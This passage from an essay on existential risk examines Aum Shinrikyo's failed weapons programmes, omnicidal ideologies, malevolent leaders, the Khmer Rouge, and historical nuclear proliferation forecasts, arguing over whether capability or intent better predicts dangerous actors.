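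The group owned about two dozen properties in Japan and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It bought a military transport helicopter from the former Soviet Union and land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb. Several members went to Serbia to search the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla for a machine that could cause earthquakes.

Bleek describes how Asahara's prophecy changed. In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only Aum members would survive it. Finally he decided that Aum should hasten it by launching attacks.

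The killing started before he reached that last stage. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret because he feared attention from the authorities. Early the next year, members killed the dead man's best friend after he tried to leave the group. A few months later they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

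In February 1990 Aum's candidates for the Japanese parliament all lost badly, and Asahara blamed a conspiracy. That April, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he declared that salvation was only for some people, and that mass destruction was necessary to purify the world and punish wrongdoers. Bleek thinks the election probably triggered the change. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, adds that Aum had never attracted as many followers as Asahara wanted, and considers this a significant reason for its turn to violence.

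In early 1990 members drove around spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin at the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport, two American naval bases and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. In 1993 they tried anthrax and then the toxin again, also with no known human casualties.

Aum had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The two attacks together killed 20, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the website of the Center for a New American Security.

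Aum's targets in 1990 are hard to explain without knowing about the group. Someone who knew only that it had a biological weapon might have expected an attack on any crowded place, but would have had no reason to expect one at a rival religion's headquarters. But Asahara's grudges explain several of the targets as well as his theology does. Voters had just kept Aum out of parliament, and the rival religion competed with it for followers.

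### Did Aum want everyone dead?

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) present Aum as a rare example of a group that sought to destroy human civilisation, and other writers have treated it as truly omnicidal. After the subway attack, the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members, some of them in prison, and came to a different view. They told him they had expected others to start a nuclear war. They believed that Aum would help them survive it and that they would then rebuild the world and hold power in Japan, so they would not have pressed Torres's doomsday button.

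The interviews are good evidence of what members hoped for, but weaker evidence of what Asahara planned. Anyone speaking after the attack had a reason to present themselves as a survivor rather than a killer. Many members also knew very little. Bleek reports that about a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the attacks and murders, while ordinary members helped to staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were for. So an ordinary member could have described his own hopes honestly and still been wrong about Asahara's.

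Even on the more sinister account of his aims, Asahara was not necessarily omnicidal. He could have wanted to hasten the apocalypse and still expected his followers to survive it. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves say that many such believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild.

A group that plans to rule the survivors should avoid weapons that would kill its own members, so this aim helps predict which weapons it would want. But if only Aum's 10,000 Japanese members had survived, more than 99.99% of humanity would still have died. The 2022 forecasting tournament would not have counted this as extinction, because it set the threshold at 5,000 survivors.

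### Why Aum failed and why it kept trying

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is a study of the group's weapons programmes based partly on interviews with former insiders, some of them on death row. Aum's chief biologist had trained in a different branch of biology and lacked practical experience with the organisms he was trying to grow. The leaders did much of the work themselves and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Danzig's team called the police "remarkably lax", but even occasional police action made Aum shelve its programmes several times.

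Bleek believes that several separate failures kept Aum from a successful biological attack, and that fixing one would probably only have led to the next. This agrees with Sandberg and Nelson's model, in which an attacker has to pass every step. It also suggests that money buys less power than one might think, because Aum had millions of dollars and still failed. But Bleek attributes the failures as much to Aum's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept.

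Danzig found it "striking that they kept coming back to this". A group that wants recruits or political concessions has little reason to persist with a weapon that doesn't work. Al-Qaeda, for example, looked into such weapons but gave them up and killed thousands of people with hijacked aircraft. Aum's beliefs may explain why it persisted. If a group wants to bring on the end of the world, a plague would serve that aim far better than a bomb in a station.

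Aum's persistence also has more ordinary explanations. Members of the inner circle had already taken part in murders, so they could not easily leave. The inflated reports may have hidden how badly the work was going. Aum had escaped punishment for its earlier crimes, and Bleek thinks this emboldened it. These pressures don't depend on belief in an apocalypse, and similar ones could keep a criminal gang or a failing company project going.

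Asahara eventually concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

### One case becomes a pattern

Few people outside Japan had heard of Aum before March 1995, but Reader describes how quickly it then became the model for terrorism in general. Four months after the subway attack, the US State Department's coordinator for counterterrorism told a conference that more such attacks were likely. By the late 1990s many officials assumed that future terrorists would be religious, would kill indiscriminately and would use chemical or biological weapons. A few specialists disagreed. David Rapoport called it wildly inaccurate to say that Aum had crossed a threshold, and thought governments should keep their attention on ordinary weapons.

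*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that senior public figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, but ten years passed without one. Meanwhile, in 2001, al-Qaeda carried out the deadliest terrorist attack in history with knives and airliners. Reader reports that specialists still debate whether the preoccupation with Aum led the United States to underestimate threats of that kind.

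The forecasters had very little evidence. If Aum is the only well-funded group since 1990 that has tried to bring about an apocalypse, and such groups appear independently at a constant average rate, a standard 95% interval for one case in 35 years runs from about one every six years to one in more than a thousand years. Aum proves that such a group can exist, which some people had doubted, but nobody can work out from one case how soon to expect the next.

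Researchers also chose to study Aum because it had carried out attacks. Groups that had similar prophecies but harmed nobody get much less attention, so the published cases make prophecy seem more likely to lead to violence than it is.

### The will without the means

Kallenborn and Ackerman looked at who else might try to end humanity. They argue case by case from known groups and ideologies and do not report a systematic search, so they cannot prove that no dangerous group exists. They conclude that several violent groups have shown an interest in causing harm on this scale, but that their ambition has vastly exceeded their capability. Like Torres, Kallenborn thinks most terrorists do not even have the ambition. He said in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023) that they "have constituencies and things they want to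 achieve".

Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that, among eight billion people, a handful want to exterminate humanity. They are reassured that this would be difficult to do alone. A group would have a better chance, but its members would usually need to share the aim. Love, family loyalty and thrill-seeking draw many people into ordinary terrorism, but would rarely persuade anyone to help destroy the world. Ideology is the remaining motive, and few ideologies call for human extinction.

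Aum suggests that this protection is weaker than it sounds. About a dozen people knew what the attacks were for, and many more helped without knowing. A leader who can keep a secret may need only a small circle of believers and a larger number of obedient staff.

Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss three ideologies that might motivate such a circle:

- *A cleansing catastrophe.* Believers hold that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Aum belongs here.
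- *Extreme environmentalism.* The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto described humanity as a "virus" or "cancer". RISE, a small group in Chicago in the 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with what the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes as environmentally conscious revolutionaries.
- *Strong negative utilitarianism.* Torres drew Kallenborn and Ackerman's attention to this one.

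RISE needed the planet to remain habitable, so a weapon that ruined the Earth would not have served its aims. Kallenborn and Ackerman use this case to argue that knowing a group's motive helps investigators anticipate its methods.

A more recent case counts against relying on such predictions. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual outside government that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. Two years later a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. His ideology was efilism, a related belief that life should end because living things suffer. Torres had reasoned that someone who wanted to end all suffering would have little use for an ordinary bomb, but this man used one. He may have wanted publicity or just used what he could get.

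### Sabotaging protection

A group too weak to destroy humanity might still stop other people from saving it. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid on course for the Earth, and a space agency prepares a mission to deflect it. If a terrorist sympathiser inside the agency sabotages the mission and there is no time for another, the group will have helped to end humanity without directly attacking anyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this an existential spoiler. They distinguish it from a direct attempt at extinction, and from "systemic harm", in which terrorism makes governments less able to deal with other dangers. Their account of the three can be set out as follows:

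| Route | Must the group want to end humanity? | Capability it needs | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | In most cases | Extraordinary | For an indirect attack, states have to respond as the attacker hopes, for example by starting a nuclear war |
| Existential spoiler | Not always | Often modest | Another catastrophe has to be close, with no time to repair the damage |
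| Systemic harm | No | Anything from low to high | Governments have to react in a way that makes another danger worse |

Saboteurs need not have extreme motives. An environmental group might sabotage an artificial climate-cooling project because it fears damage to ecosystems, without wanting anyone to die. The doomsday-button test would fail to flag any member of that group.

Timing limits the danger of sabotage. If terrorists disrupt a climate summit, governments can hold another one. The asteroid 2022 AP7 is one or two kilometres across and might end humanity if it hit the Earth. Astronomers do not expect it to cross the Earth's orbit for centuries, so sabotaging a deflection test today would probably achieve nothing.

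Kallenborn and Ackerman recommend backups, such as encouraging allied countries to test their own systems for deflecting asteroids. If two missions could each deflect an asteroid alone, and a saboteur had an independent 10% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping both would be 1%. A backup also protects against a faulty rocket. It helps little if one insider can reach both missions, so the agencies would still need to know something about their staff.

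The US response to Aum resembles what Kallenborn and Ackerman call systemic harm, though on a far smaller scale. If the specialists Reader cites are right that the response drew attention away from hijackings, Aum weakened American defences against an unrelated danger.

### The trouble with "apocalyptic"

Kallenborn and Ackerman also want intelligence or police agencies to watch for groups that might want to end the world, including those that hold active apocalyptic beliefs but have never committed an act of terrorism. They acknowledge that this could conflict with freedom of religion and speech. Meggitt, a scholar of religion at Cambridge, questions whether apocalyptic belief is a useful warning sign at all.

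Researchers disagree about what "apocalyptic" terrorism means. Meggitt, in *The study of terrorism and the problem of "apocalyptic"*, finds that some use the term for any terrorism that threatens humanity's existence. Others add that the terrorists must want a new world to follow, and a third group means terrorism connected in some way to ancient religious texts about the end of time. A reader who confuses these meanings could easily conclude that a group with an old belief about the end of the world threatens everyone's survival.

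The belief is also common among peaceful people. Jehovah's Witnesses have kept apocalyptic ideas at the centre of their faith for generations. The Shakers, who expected the return of Christ, are better known for design and new ideas about gender. Meggitt thinks one could even argue that such beliefs protect against terrorism, much as some researchers have argued that non-violent extremism counters violent extremism.

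The strength of apocalyptic belief doesn't reliably predict violence either. Meggitt reports that groups described as apocalyptic are often most violent when the belief is fading and members are starting to leave. Aum's history partly fits this pattern. Its first murder victim was a man who wanted to leave, and the worst of its violence came after it had failed to win over the public. Members had also committed four murders before Asahara taught that mass destruction would purify the world, which counts against the view that doctrine drove the killing from the start. Part of that teaching's purpose may have been to justify the violence they had already begun.

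Meggitt's other example is Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. One scholar treated a quotation from the Book of Revelation in Breivik's manifesto as evidence that the book still inspires hatred of Muslims. Meggitt points out that it is the only quotation from Revelation in the manifesto's 1,518 pages, and that Breivik quoted Tennyson's poems just as often.

Meggitt suggests a moratorium on the word in terrorism research, though he doubts it would work. In his longer article, *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, he accepts that researchers are unlikely to abandon the idea and asks them to define it more narrowly. Beliefs may still matter despite his criticism. Jehovah's Witnesses expect God to end the present order, while Asahara came to believe that his followers should do it themselves. An investigator would learn more by asking whether members think they must act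 than by asking whether they expect the world to end.

### Malevolent leaders

Terrorist groups have usually lacked the means to achieve their extreme aims, while rulers may already have an army, a police force and a treasury. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) therefore focuses on leaders, and on their personalities more than their doctrines. Althaus and Baumann point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, including Hitler and Stalin, were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history.

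*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* uses "malevolent" to describe people who score very high on at least some of four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits lie on a continuum. The paper is about the rare people who would enjoy watching torture, or would kill former friends just to consolidate power, rather than the many who flatter their bosses or enjoy a political opponent's minor mishap.

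Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people often rise to power, that history suggests they have done enormous harm once in power, and that future technology could let them do permanent harm. Even a malevolent leader who doesn't want extinction might make a great war more likely or gain control of advanced AI. Althaus and Baumann are also concerned about "suffering risks", futures that contain suffering on an immense scale.

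Their proposals include better research on malevolence and ways to keep malevolent people from gaining influence. Someone who wants power can lie on a personality questionnaire, so the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the essay, emphasises the value of tests that people cannot manipulate.

The historical evidence has a gap because it starts from catastrophes and works back to the leaders. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 national leaders are highly malevolent, and that 5 of those 50 commit mass atrocities, as do 10 of the other 950.

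| Type of leader | Number | Commit atrocities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly malevolent | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Others | 950 | 10 | About 1% |

With these numbers, a malevolent leader would be about ten times as dangerous as any other. Yet a perfect test for malevolence that kept all 50 malevolent leaders out of office would prevent at most a third of the atrocities, and 45 of the people it excluded would never have committed one. With other numbers, the test could prevent nearly all of them. To find out which numbers are realistic, researchers would have to assess leaders who did nothing terrible by the same standard as those who did, preferably without knowing which were which.

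Personality is also hard to separate from ideology. Effective Thesis' *Reducing Risks from Malevolent Actors* gives a proposed definition of what the dark traits share: a tendency to pursue one's own benefit at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. If the justifying beliefs are part of the trait, a researcher cannot easily ask whether the trait or the beliefs caused a massacre. *What is malevolence?* adds that people with dark traits can hold sincere moral convictions, and that others often fail to recognise the traits for this reason. A screening test for dark traits would also miss a fanatic who was kind to his family, scored normally on every trait and believed that a better world required millions of deaths.

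### The Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 until January 1979 and showed that a government can kill a great many people without advanced weapons. It emptied the cities, abolished money and forced the population into agricultural labour. Its forces executed officials of the previous government, educated people, members of ethnic and religious minorities and eventually many of its own officials. Hunger, disease and overwork killed many more.

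Most estimates of the death toll fall between 1.5 million and 2 million, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the country's population of about 8 million. That is at least 75,000 times as many people as Aum killed with sarin. Executioners often used farm tools and clubs to save ammunition. A list of dangerous technologies would have given no warning of this, because it would not have included farm tools.

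Doctrine helps explain much of what the regime did. It accounts for the choice of victims, since the leaders saw city dwellers and educated people as enemies of the peasant society they wanted to build. It also helps explain why they accepted the losses they did, including much of their own workforce. When harvests fell short of impossible targets, the leaders blamed sabotage and ordered more purges instead of changing the plan.

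Doctrine alone does not explain the Khmer Rouge's killings. Communist governments elsewhere collectivised farms and persecuted supposed class enemies without killing so large a share of their people. The Khmer Rouge also came to power through a civil war, during which the United States bombed much of the countryside, and it might never have governed Cambodia in peacetime. Pol Pot's personality may have mattered too, but many people who met him found him gentle and charming, which suggests that screening people by personal impressions is unreliable. Historians have only this one case, so they cannot test what would have happened without the war, the doctrine or Pol Pot.

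Deaths under the Khmer Rouge amounted to at most about 0.05% of the world's population, which is far from extinction. Killing with hand tools takes many obedient people, and the regime could reach only victims within its borders. Its rule ended when Vietnam invaded. The leaders' doctrine also gave them a reason not to kill everyone, because the society they wanted needed peasants. A government with similar aims could cause a global catastrophe only if it controlled far more territory, or if it had a weapon that worked far beyond its borders and was willing to risk retaliation.

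## The record of states and nuclear weapons

The Khmer Rouge had no means of making a weapon that worked far beyond its borders. Many other governments have been able to make nuclear weapons since 1945, but most have never built one. Their choices are the longest real test of whether capability or motive better predicts who becomes dangerous. The test covers only who acquires the weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, so nobody can check in the same way which states would.

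### The forecasts of 1963

In March 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons. That month US president John F. Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 six states had the weapons, and a seventh, India, had tested a device. Today there are nine: the original four (with Russia in place of the Soviet Union), China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

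*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) traces Kennedy's warning to a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and many others could follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

The technical side of the forecast was reasonable. According to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), a country needed a supply of uranium, a way to enrich it or to extract plutonium from a reactor, and the skill to design and build a weapon. Several countries could meet these requirements or soon would. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) estimated that a minimal programme would cost $140–180 million up to the first test. After that, each year's production of one or two small weapons would cost $20–30 million.

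But the officials who made these forecasts did not look only at technology. McNamara's study had a column for each country's motivation. The CIA estimate, which other intelligence agencies had helped to prepare, put differences in political determination ahead of differences in wealth and skill. It identified eight countries that could build a nuclear force within a decade, yet expected no widespread proliferation in that time. The table sets its technical estimates beside the motives in McNamara's study, as Lavoy reproduces them:

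| Country | Time from decision to first test | Motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Very low | No weapons |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Moderate to high | Weapons by 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Unclear | No weapons |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Moderate | No weapons |
| India | 4–5 years | Low, but depends on China | First test in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Low | No weapons |
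| Japan | 5–6 years | Very low, but depends on China | No weapons |
| China | Programme under way | High | First test in 1964 |

How soon a country could have tested a device is a poor guide to whether it built weapons. Canada could have tested one soonest and never did. The ratings in the motivation column are a better guide, since the two countries with the highest ratings both built weapons. But they don't explain why India built weapons after China's test while Japan did not, or why West Germany did not despite having a higher rating than India.

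Motive without capability was not enough either. Egypt never got nuclear weapons, although McNamara rated its motivation as highly as Israel's. He thought Egypt would need more than ten years. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons, and Lavoy reports that both refused.

The motivation ratings deserve less credit than the table suggests. American analysts already knew that China had a weapons programme, so they were partly inferring its motives from its actions. They also struggled to judge intentions when a government hid them. In 1963 they expected Israel to try to produce a weapon unless outside pressure deterred it, but a year later they concluded that its leaders had probably not yet decided. Burr (2012), in *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities*, notes that according to the historian Avner Cohen, Israel's prime minister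 had taken the basic decisions in 1962, so the later estimate was less accurate than the earlier one.

Estimates of capability could be wrong too. In 1966 the intelligence agencies correctly identified South Africa as a country that might want nuclear weapons, but thought it would need substantial outside help to build them. South Africa later built six weapons.

Kennedy's warning is also an imperfect test of forecasting from capability, because it was conditional. He said the number might grow "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and he had reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for the ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban that summer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which reported to President Johnson in 1965, thought a major American effort could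 halt or slow the spread. Some of the predicted nuclear powers that never emerged may not have wanted the weapons, while treaties, allies or threats of lost aid may have kept others from building them.

### Why states want nuclear weapons

A month after China's first nuclear test, Walt Rostow, the State Department's chief policy planner, argued in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (1964) that the United States should study what drove each government's decision about nuclear weapons and act on those factors directly. He thought officials were wavering between general arms control proposals and piecemeal pressure on particular countries.

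*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) is the best-known study of that question. Sagan cites an estimate that about thirty countries by then had the industry and expertise to build a nuclear weapon quickly, several times the number that had done so. He compared three explanations, which he called models.

Under the *security model*, states build nuclear weapons to protect themselves against foreign threats, especially nuclear ones. Each new nuclear power frightens its rivals, so proliferation spreads from one rival to the next. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb, China to American threats and later to Soviet hostility, India to China, and Pakistan to India. A state that faces no such threat, or trusts a nuclear ally to protect it, does not need its own nuclear weapons.

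This model is mostly about incentives, as in Bostrom's type 2a.

Sagan objected that the evidence relies on leaders' explanations and on timing. Leaders have an interest in claiming that they acted for the nation's safety, and scholars too often start from a decision and search backwards for the threat that "must" have caused it. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with a 1974 remark by Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, that a country satisfied with its conventional arms would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme. Bhutto had started Pakistan's programme two years earlier, so he was not a neutral source.

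In the *domestic politics model*, states seek nuclear weapons because people inside the country would benefit from them. Nuclear scientists want money and prestige for their laboratories, parts of the armed forces want new roles, and politicians want votes. A foreign threat gives them a chance to push for the weapons.

Sagan's main example is India, which neither rushed to build a bomb after China's test nor sought a firm promise of protection from a nuclear power. India would be expected to do one or the other if the test had made an Indian bomb a necessity. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that India could have a bomb in 18 months, and fifty of them for less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb but agreed to preparatory work on a "peaceful" explosion. Bhabha's successor then stopped the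 work.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, almost ten years after China. Indira Gandhi's government was unpopular at the time and was breaking a railway strike. Her defence minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the explosion, and her foreign minister 48 hours before. In the following month her public support rose by a third.

This is good evidence that the armed forces did not drive the decision, but weaker evidence about Gandhi's own reasons. A leader worried about foreign pressure might also have kept the test secret from most of her ministers. Sagan acknowledges that nobody has firm evidence of why she approved it.

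In the *norms model*, a government builds nuclear weapons, or gives them up, because of what the choice says about the kind of country it is. The CIA described something similar in 1963, when it judged that the main purpose of France's nuclear force was to raise French prestige and help France lead a Europe less dependent on the United States. France also fits the security model, since it had reason to doubt that Americans would risk their own cities to defend Paris. Because one decision can serve both purposes, counting the cases that fit each model will not distinguish between the models.

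According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Sagan's difficulty with the security model is that states in dangerous regions, such as Egypt and Ukraine, have stopped seeking the bomb or never sought it. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that domestic politics and norms matter but that security considerations shape them. He may be right, though a security explanation that can account for every other influence becomes hard to disprove. Debs and Monteiro offer a narrower security explanation, expecting a state to build nuclear weapons only if it faces a serious threat, lacks a reliable ally, and is strong or protected enough to deter enemies from attacking before it finishes. The first two conditions concern the state's willingness to build the weapons, and the third concerns its opportunity to do so.

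### What the statistics add

Political scientists have also compared large numbers of countries, because case histories cannot show how much wealth or danger matters on average. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) follows countries from 1945 to 2000 through three stages: exploring nuclear weapons, pursuing them and acquiring them. It uses hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country will take the next step in a given year if it has not already done so. Proliferation was more likely among countries that were economically developed, faced external threats, had no great-power protector and were less integrated into the world economy. The first of these factors is mostly about capability and the rest are mostly about motives and incentives, so the findings do not settle the argument for either side.

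*Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) separates having a weapons programme from possessing a weapon. In the 2007 article based on these data, technical capability and security concerns helped to explain which states started programmes, while security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which states acquired weapons. Members of the NPT were less likely to start a programme, but the treaty does not explain the whole difference, because governments with no interest in nuclear weapons had the least reason to refuse to sign.

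Earlier studies had detected almost no effect of a country's type of government on whether it pursued nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012) found this puzzling, because Libya under Muammar Gaddafi and Iraq under Saddam Hussein did not seem like typical states. When they separated dictators who rule personally from other authoritarian governments, they found that the personal dictators were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This result favours looking closely at actors, since a broad category such as "autocracy" had hidden it.

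All these studies rely on few cases and uncertain dates. Only ten states, counting South Africa, have built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one can change the results. A researcher also has to enter a single year for when India began, but Lavoy writes that by 1966 India had been running a covert bomb programme for more than a decade, while Sagan describes years of argument and a programme that stopped and started. Researchers at the US government laboratory PNNL later built a forecasting model and tested it on past years, treating Singh and Way's categories as the truth. They acknowledged that the model was not perfectly calibrated, and any mistakes in those categories would affect their test too.

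Supply-side research is about whether outside help lets a state get closer to a nuclear weapon than it could alone. The most useful help is with the hardest steps, such as enriching uranium, extracting plutonium or designing the weapon. France supplied Israel's reactor at Dimona, and China helped Pakistan. States that received such help have been more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than states that did not.

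It is hard to tell how much of that difference the help caused. Fuhrmann (2008), in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, studied trade in civilian nuclear technology and found that states already pursuing weapons were more likely to receive it. A government may therefore seek help because it already wants a bomb. Help can also fail. Libya bought enrichment equipment on the black market but gave up its programme in 2003 without having made a weapon.

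Fuhrmann later argued that civilian nuclear cooperation makes a weapons programme more likely to begin, because it lowers the cost and makes leaders more confident of success. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) disputes how much this matters in practice. It argues that nuclear power improves a country's technical capacity to build weapons but can also reduce its incentive to try, because a secret programme would be easier to detect and the country would have more to lose from sanctions.

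### Japan, South Africa and North Korea

Japan has had the skill and industry to build nuclear weapons for more than half a century. In 1963 the CIA thought Japan could have bombs ready for delivery by aircraft by 1970, but doubted it would try because of a "deep-rooted reluctance". Since then China and North Korea have become nuclear powers, and Japan has relied on American protection. The obvious explanations for why it has not built its own weapons are the American alliance and the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Because Japan has both, its history cannot show whether either alone would be enough.

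South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the government had feared Soviet expansion and the build-up of Cuban forces in Angola from 1975. In an emergency, it had planned to reveal or test a weapon, hoping to shock the United States into helping it. Sagan reports that de Klerk said the threat had since receded, citing a ceasefire in Angola, an agreement on independence for Namibia and the end of the Cold War.

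That account fits the security model well, but not all the dates support it. Lavoy puts the start of the crash programme in 1973, two years before the Cuban build-up. The government also gave up the weapons shortly before it gave up white minority rule, and it may not have wanted to leave them to its successors. De Klerk had good reason not to stress this motive in public. Whichever motive mattered more, South Africa's leaders lost their reasons for having the weapons in 1989, while the country kept the technical ability to make them.

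North Korea is far poorer than either country. Hundreds of thousands of its people died in a famine in the 1990s, and it has faced heavy sanctions. It still left the NPT in 2003, tested its first device in 2006 and had carried out six tests by 2017. Its leaders had powerful enemies, had lost their Soviet protector and did not have to answer to voters.

But to build the bomb, North Korea relied on more than determination. It had uranium, a reactor and scientists trained in the Soviet Union, and it obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan. The CIA had warned in 1963 that a country with a strong enough motive might import what it lacked. A list of capable countries goes out of date when a determined country acquires the means to build a bomb. Neither North Korea nor Pakistan was among the agency's eight candidates or in the table McNamara gave Kennedy.

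### Capability multiplied by intent

Defence analysts had already combined the two considerations in a formula. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer proposed that

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

If either capability or intent is zero, so is the perceived threat. British nuclear weapons could kill millions of Americans, but hardly any Americans worry about them. Egypt was the opposite case in 1963, when it strongly wanted nuclear weapons but had almost no ability to build them.

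Nobody has a scale for measuring the two factors, so the formula is a reminder to consider both rather than a calculation. Singer was also describing how governments perceive threats, which they can get wrong. They tend to read hostile intent into a rival's weapons. If a rival doubles its forces and analysts raise their estimate of its hostility by half for that reason alone, the perceived threat triples, even though the analysts have learned only one new fact.

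Governments can also make the reverse mistake of treating evidence about what a ruler wants as a substitute for evidence about what weapons he has. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials had ample evidence that Saddam Hussein was hostile and had once wanted nuclear weapons. Lavoy notes that inspectors later found none of the weapons of mass destruction that Iraq was supposed to have.

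In 2001 the US Defense Department moved from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning in its Quadrennial Defense Review, a regular statement of military plans. American planners had spent the 1990s preparing for two large regional wars at once, usually with Iraq and North Korea in mind. Now they were to focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be or where the war might happen. The department made the change because the United States could not know which countries or groups would threaten it decades later, but could anticipate the methods they might use, such as surprise attacks, missiles or attacks on computer networks.

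This is close to the technology-first argument about existential risk. Both are attractive because weapons take years to develop, while a government can change in a day. The review appeared less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, which had made it easy to believe that the next enemy would be a surprise.

Critics objected that a list of things an unnamed enemy might do has no natural end. Without some idea of who the enemy is, planners cannot say how much defence is enough or which danger to accept to reduce another. They also cannot judge whether a threat of retaliation would work, because that depends on what the enemy values. In practice, planners have to assume some kind of opponent, and an unstated assumption is hard to challenge. By 2018 the department's National Defense Strategy named China and Russia as its main concerns.

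The approach still makes sense for equipment that will be in service for forty years, since nobody can predict intentions that far ahead. It is less suitable for deciding which country to negotiate with next year.

### Weapons that need no state

Capability limits which states can become nuclear powers, and motives and incentives help to explain which of the capable states do. A determined government can raise its own capability, so the limit is looser than it looks, but it has still kept the number of possible nuclear powers to a few dozen at most.

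Restraint is valuable when only a small number of states can build nuclear weapons. If two-thirds of thirty capable states abstain, ten remain, and other governments can watch, threaten or bargain with all of them. The same rate of restraint would achieve little with a weapon that individuals could make. In Righetti's model of biological attacks, about 20 million people have science or engineering degrees outside laboratory biology. If AI or some other advance gave all of them the ability to start a pandemic, and only one in a million wanted to, 20 people would be both willing and able.

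Many of the things that hold states back would also not restrain a person working alone. Japan can rely on an ally's protection, and a country with nuclear power stations has an economy that sanctions could damage. A state has territory that others can retaliate against. In India, the scientists who wanted a bomb had to persuade prime ministers, and for years they failed, whereas a person working alone would not need anyone's approval.

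## Wealth, power and competition

Building a nuclear arsenal or running an oil industry still takes an organisation with a great deal of money, staff and political influence, and few such organisations want a catastrophe. But concentrated wealth and power can contribute to one in three ways. The prospect of gaining more can motivate actors to risk other people's lives. The wealth and power an actor already has can give it the means to do serious harm. And if a small group took permanent control of the world, the result could itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.

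### Private gains and shared losses

A company that develops a risky technology keeps much of the profit if things go well, while the whole world shares the loss if they go badly. Some invented numbers show how this could affect its choices. Suppose the owners would gain 10 units from a successful project and lose 100, including their own lives, in a global disaster. If p is the probability of disaster, the project is worthwhile for them as long as

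(1 − p) × 10 > p × 100

The project is worthwhile for its owners whenever p, the probability of disaster, is below about 9%. If the world would gain 1,000 units from success and lose a million from disaster, the project is worthwhile for the world only when p is below about 0.1%. The owners would therefore accept a risk about 90 times as high as makes sense for the world, even without wishing to hurt anybody. Courts normally narrow this gap by making companies pay for the damage they cause, but no court could collect damages after human extinction.

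In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes climate change as largely a matter of "public risks and private benefits". He reports that the fossil fuel industry paid scientists, firms and fake community groups to cast doubt on climate science, and that several large companies suppressed their own research. He says Exxon has coordinated efforts across the industry since the 1980s to discredit the science and block international climate policy.

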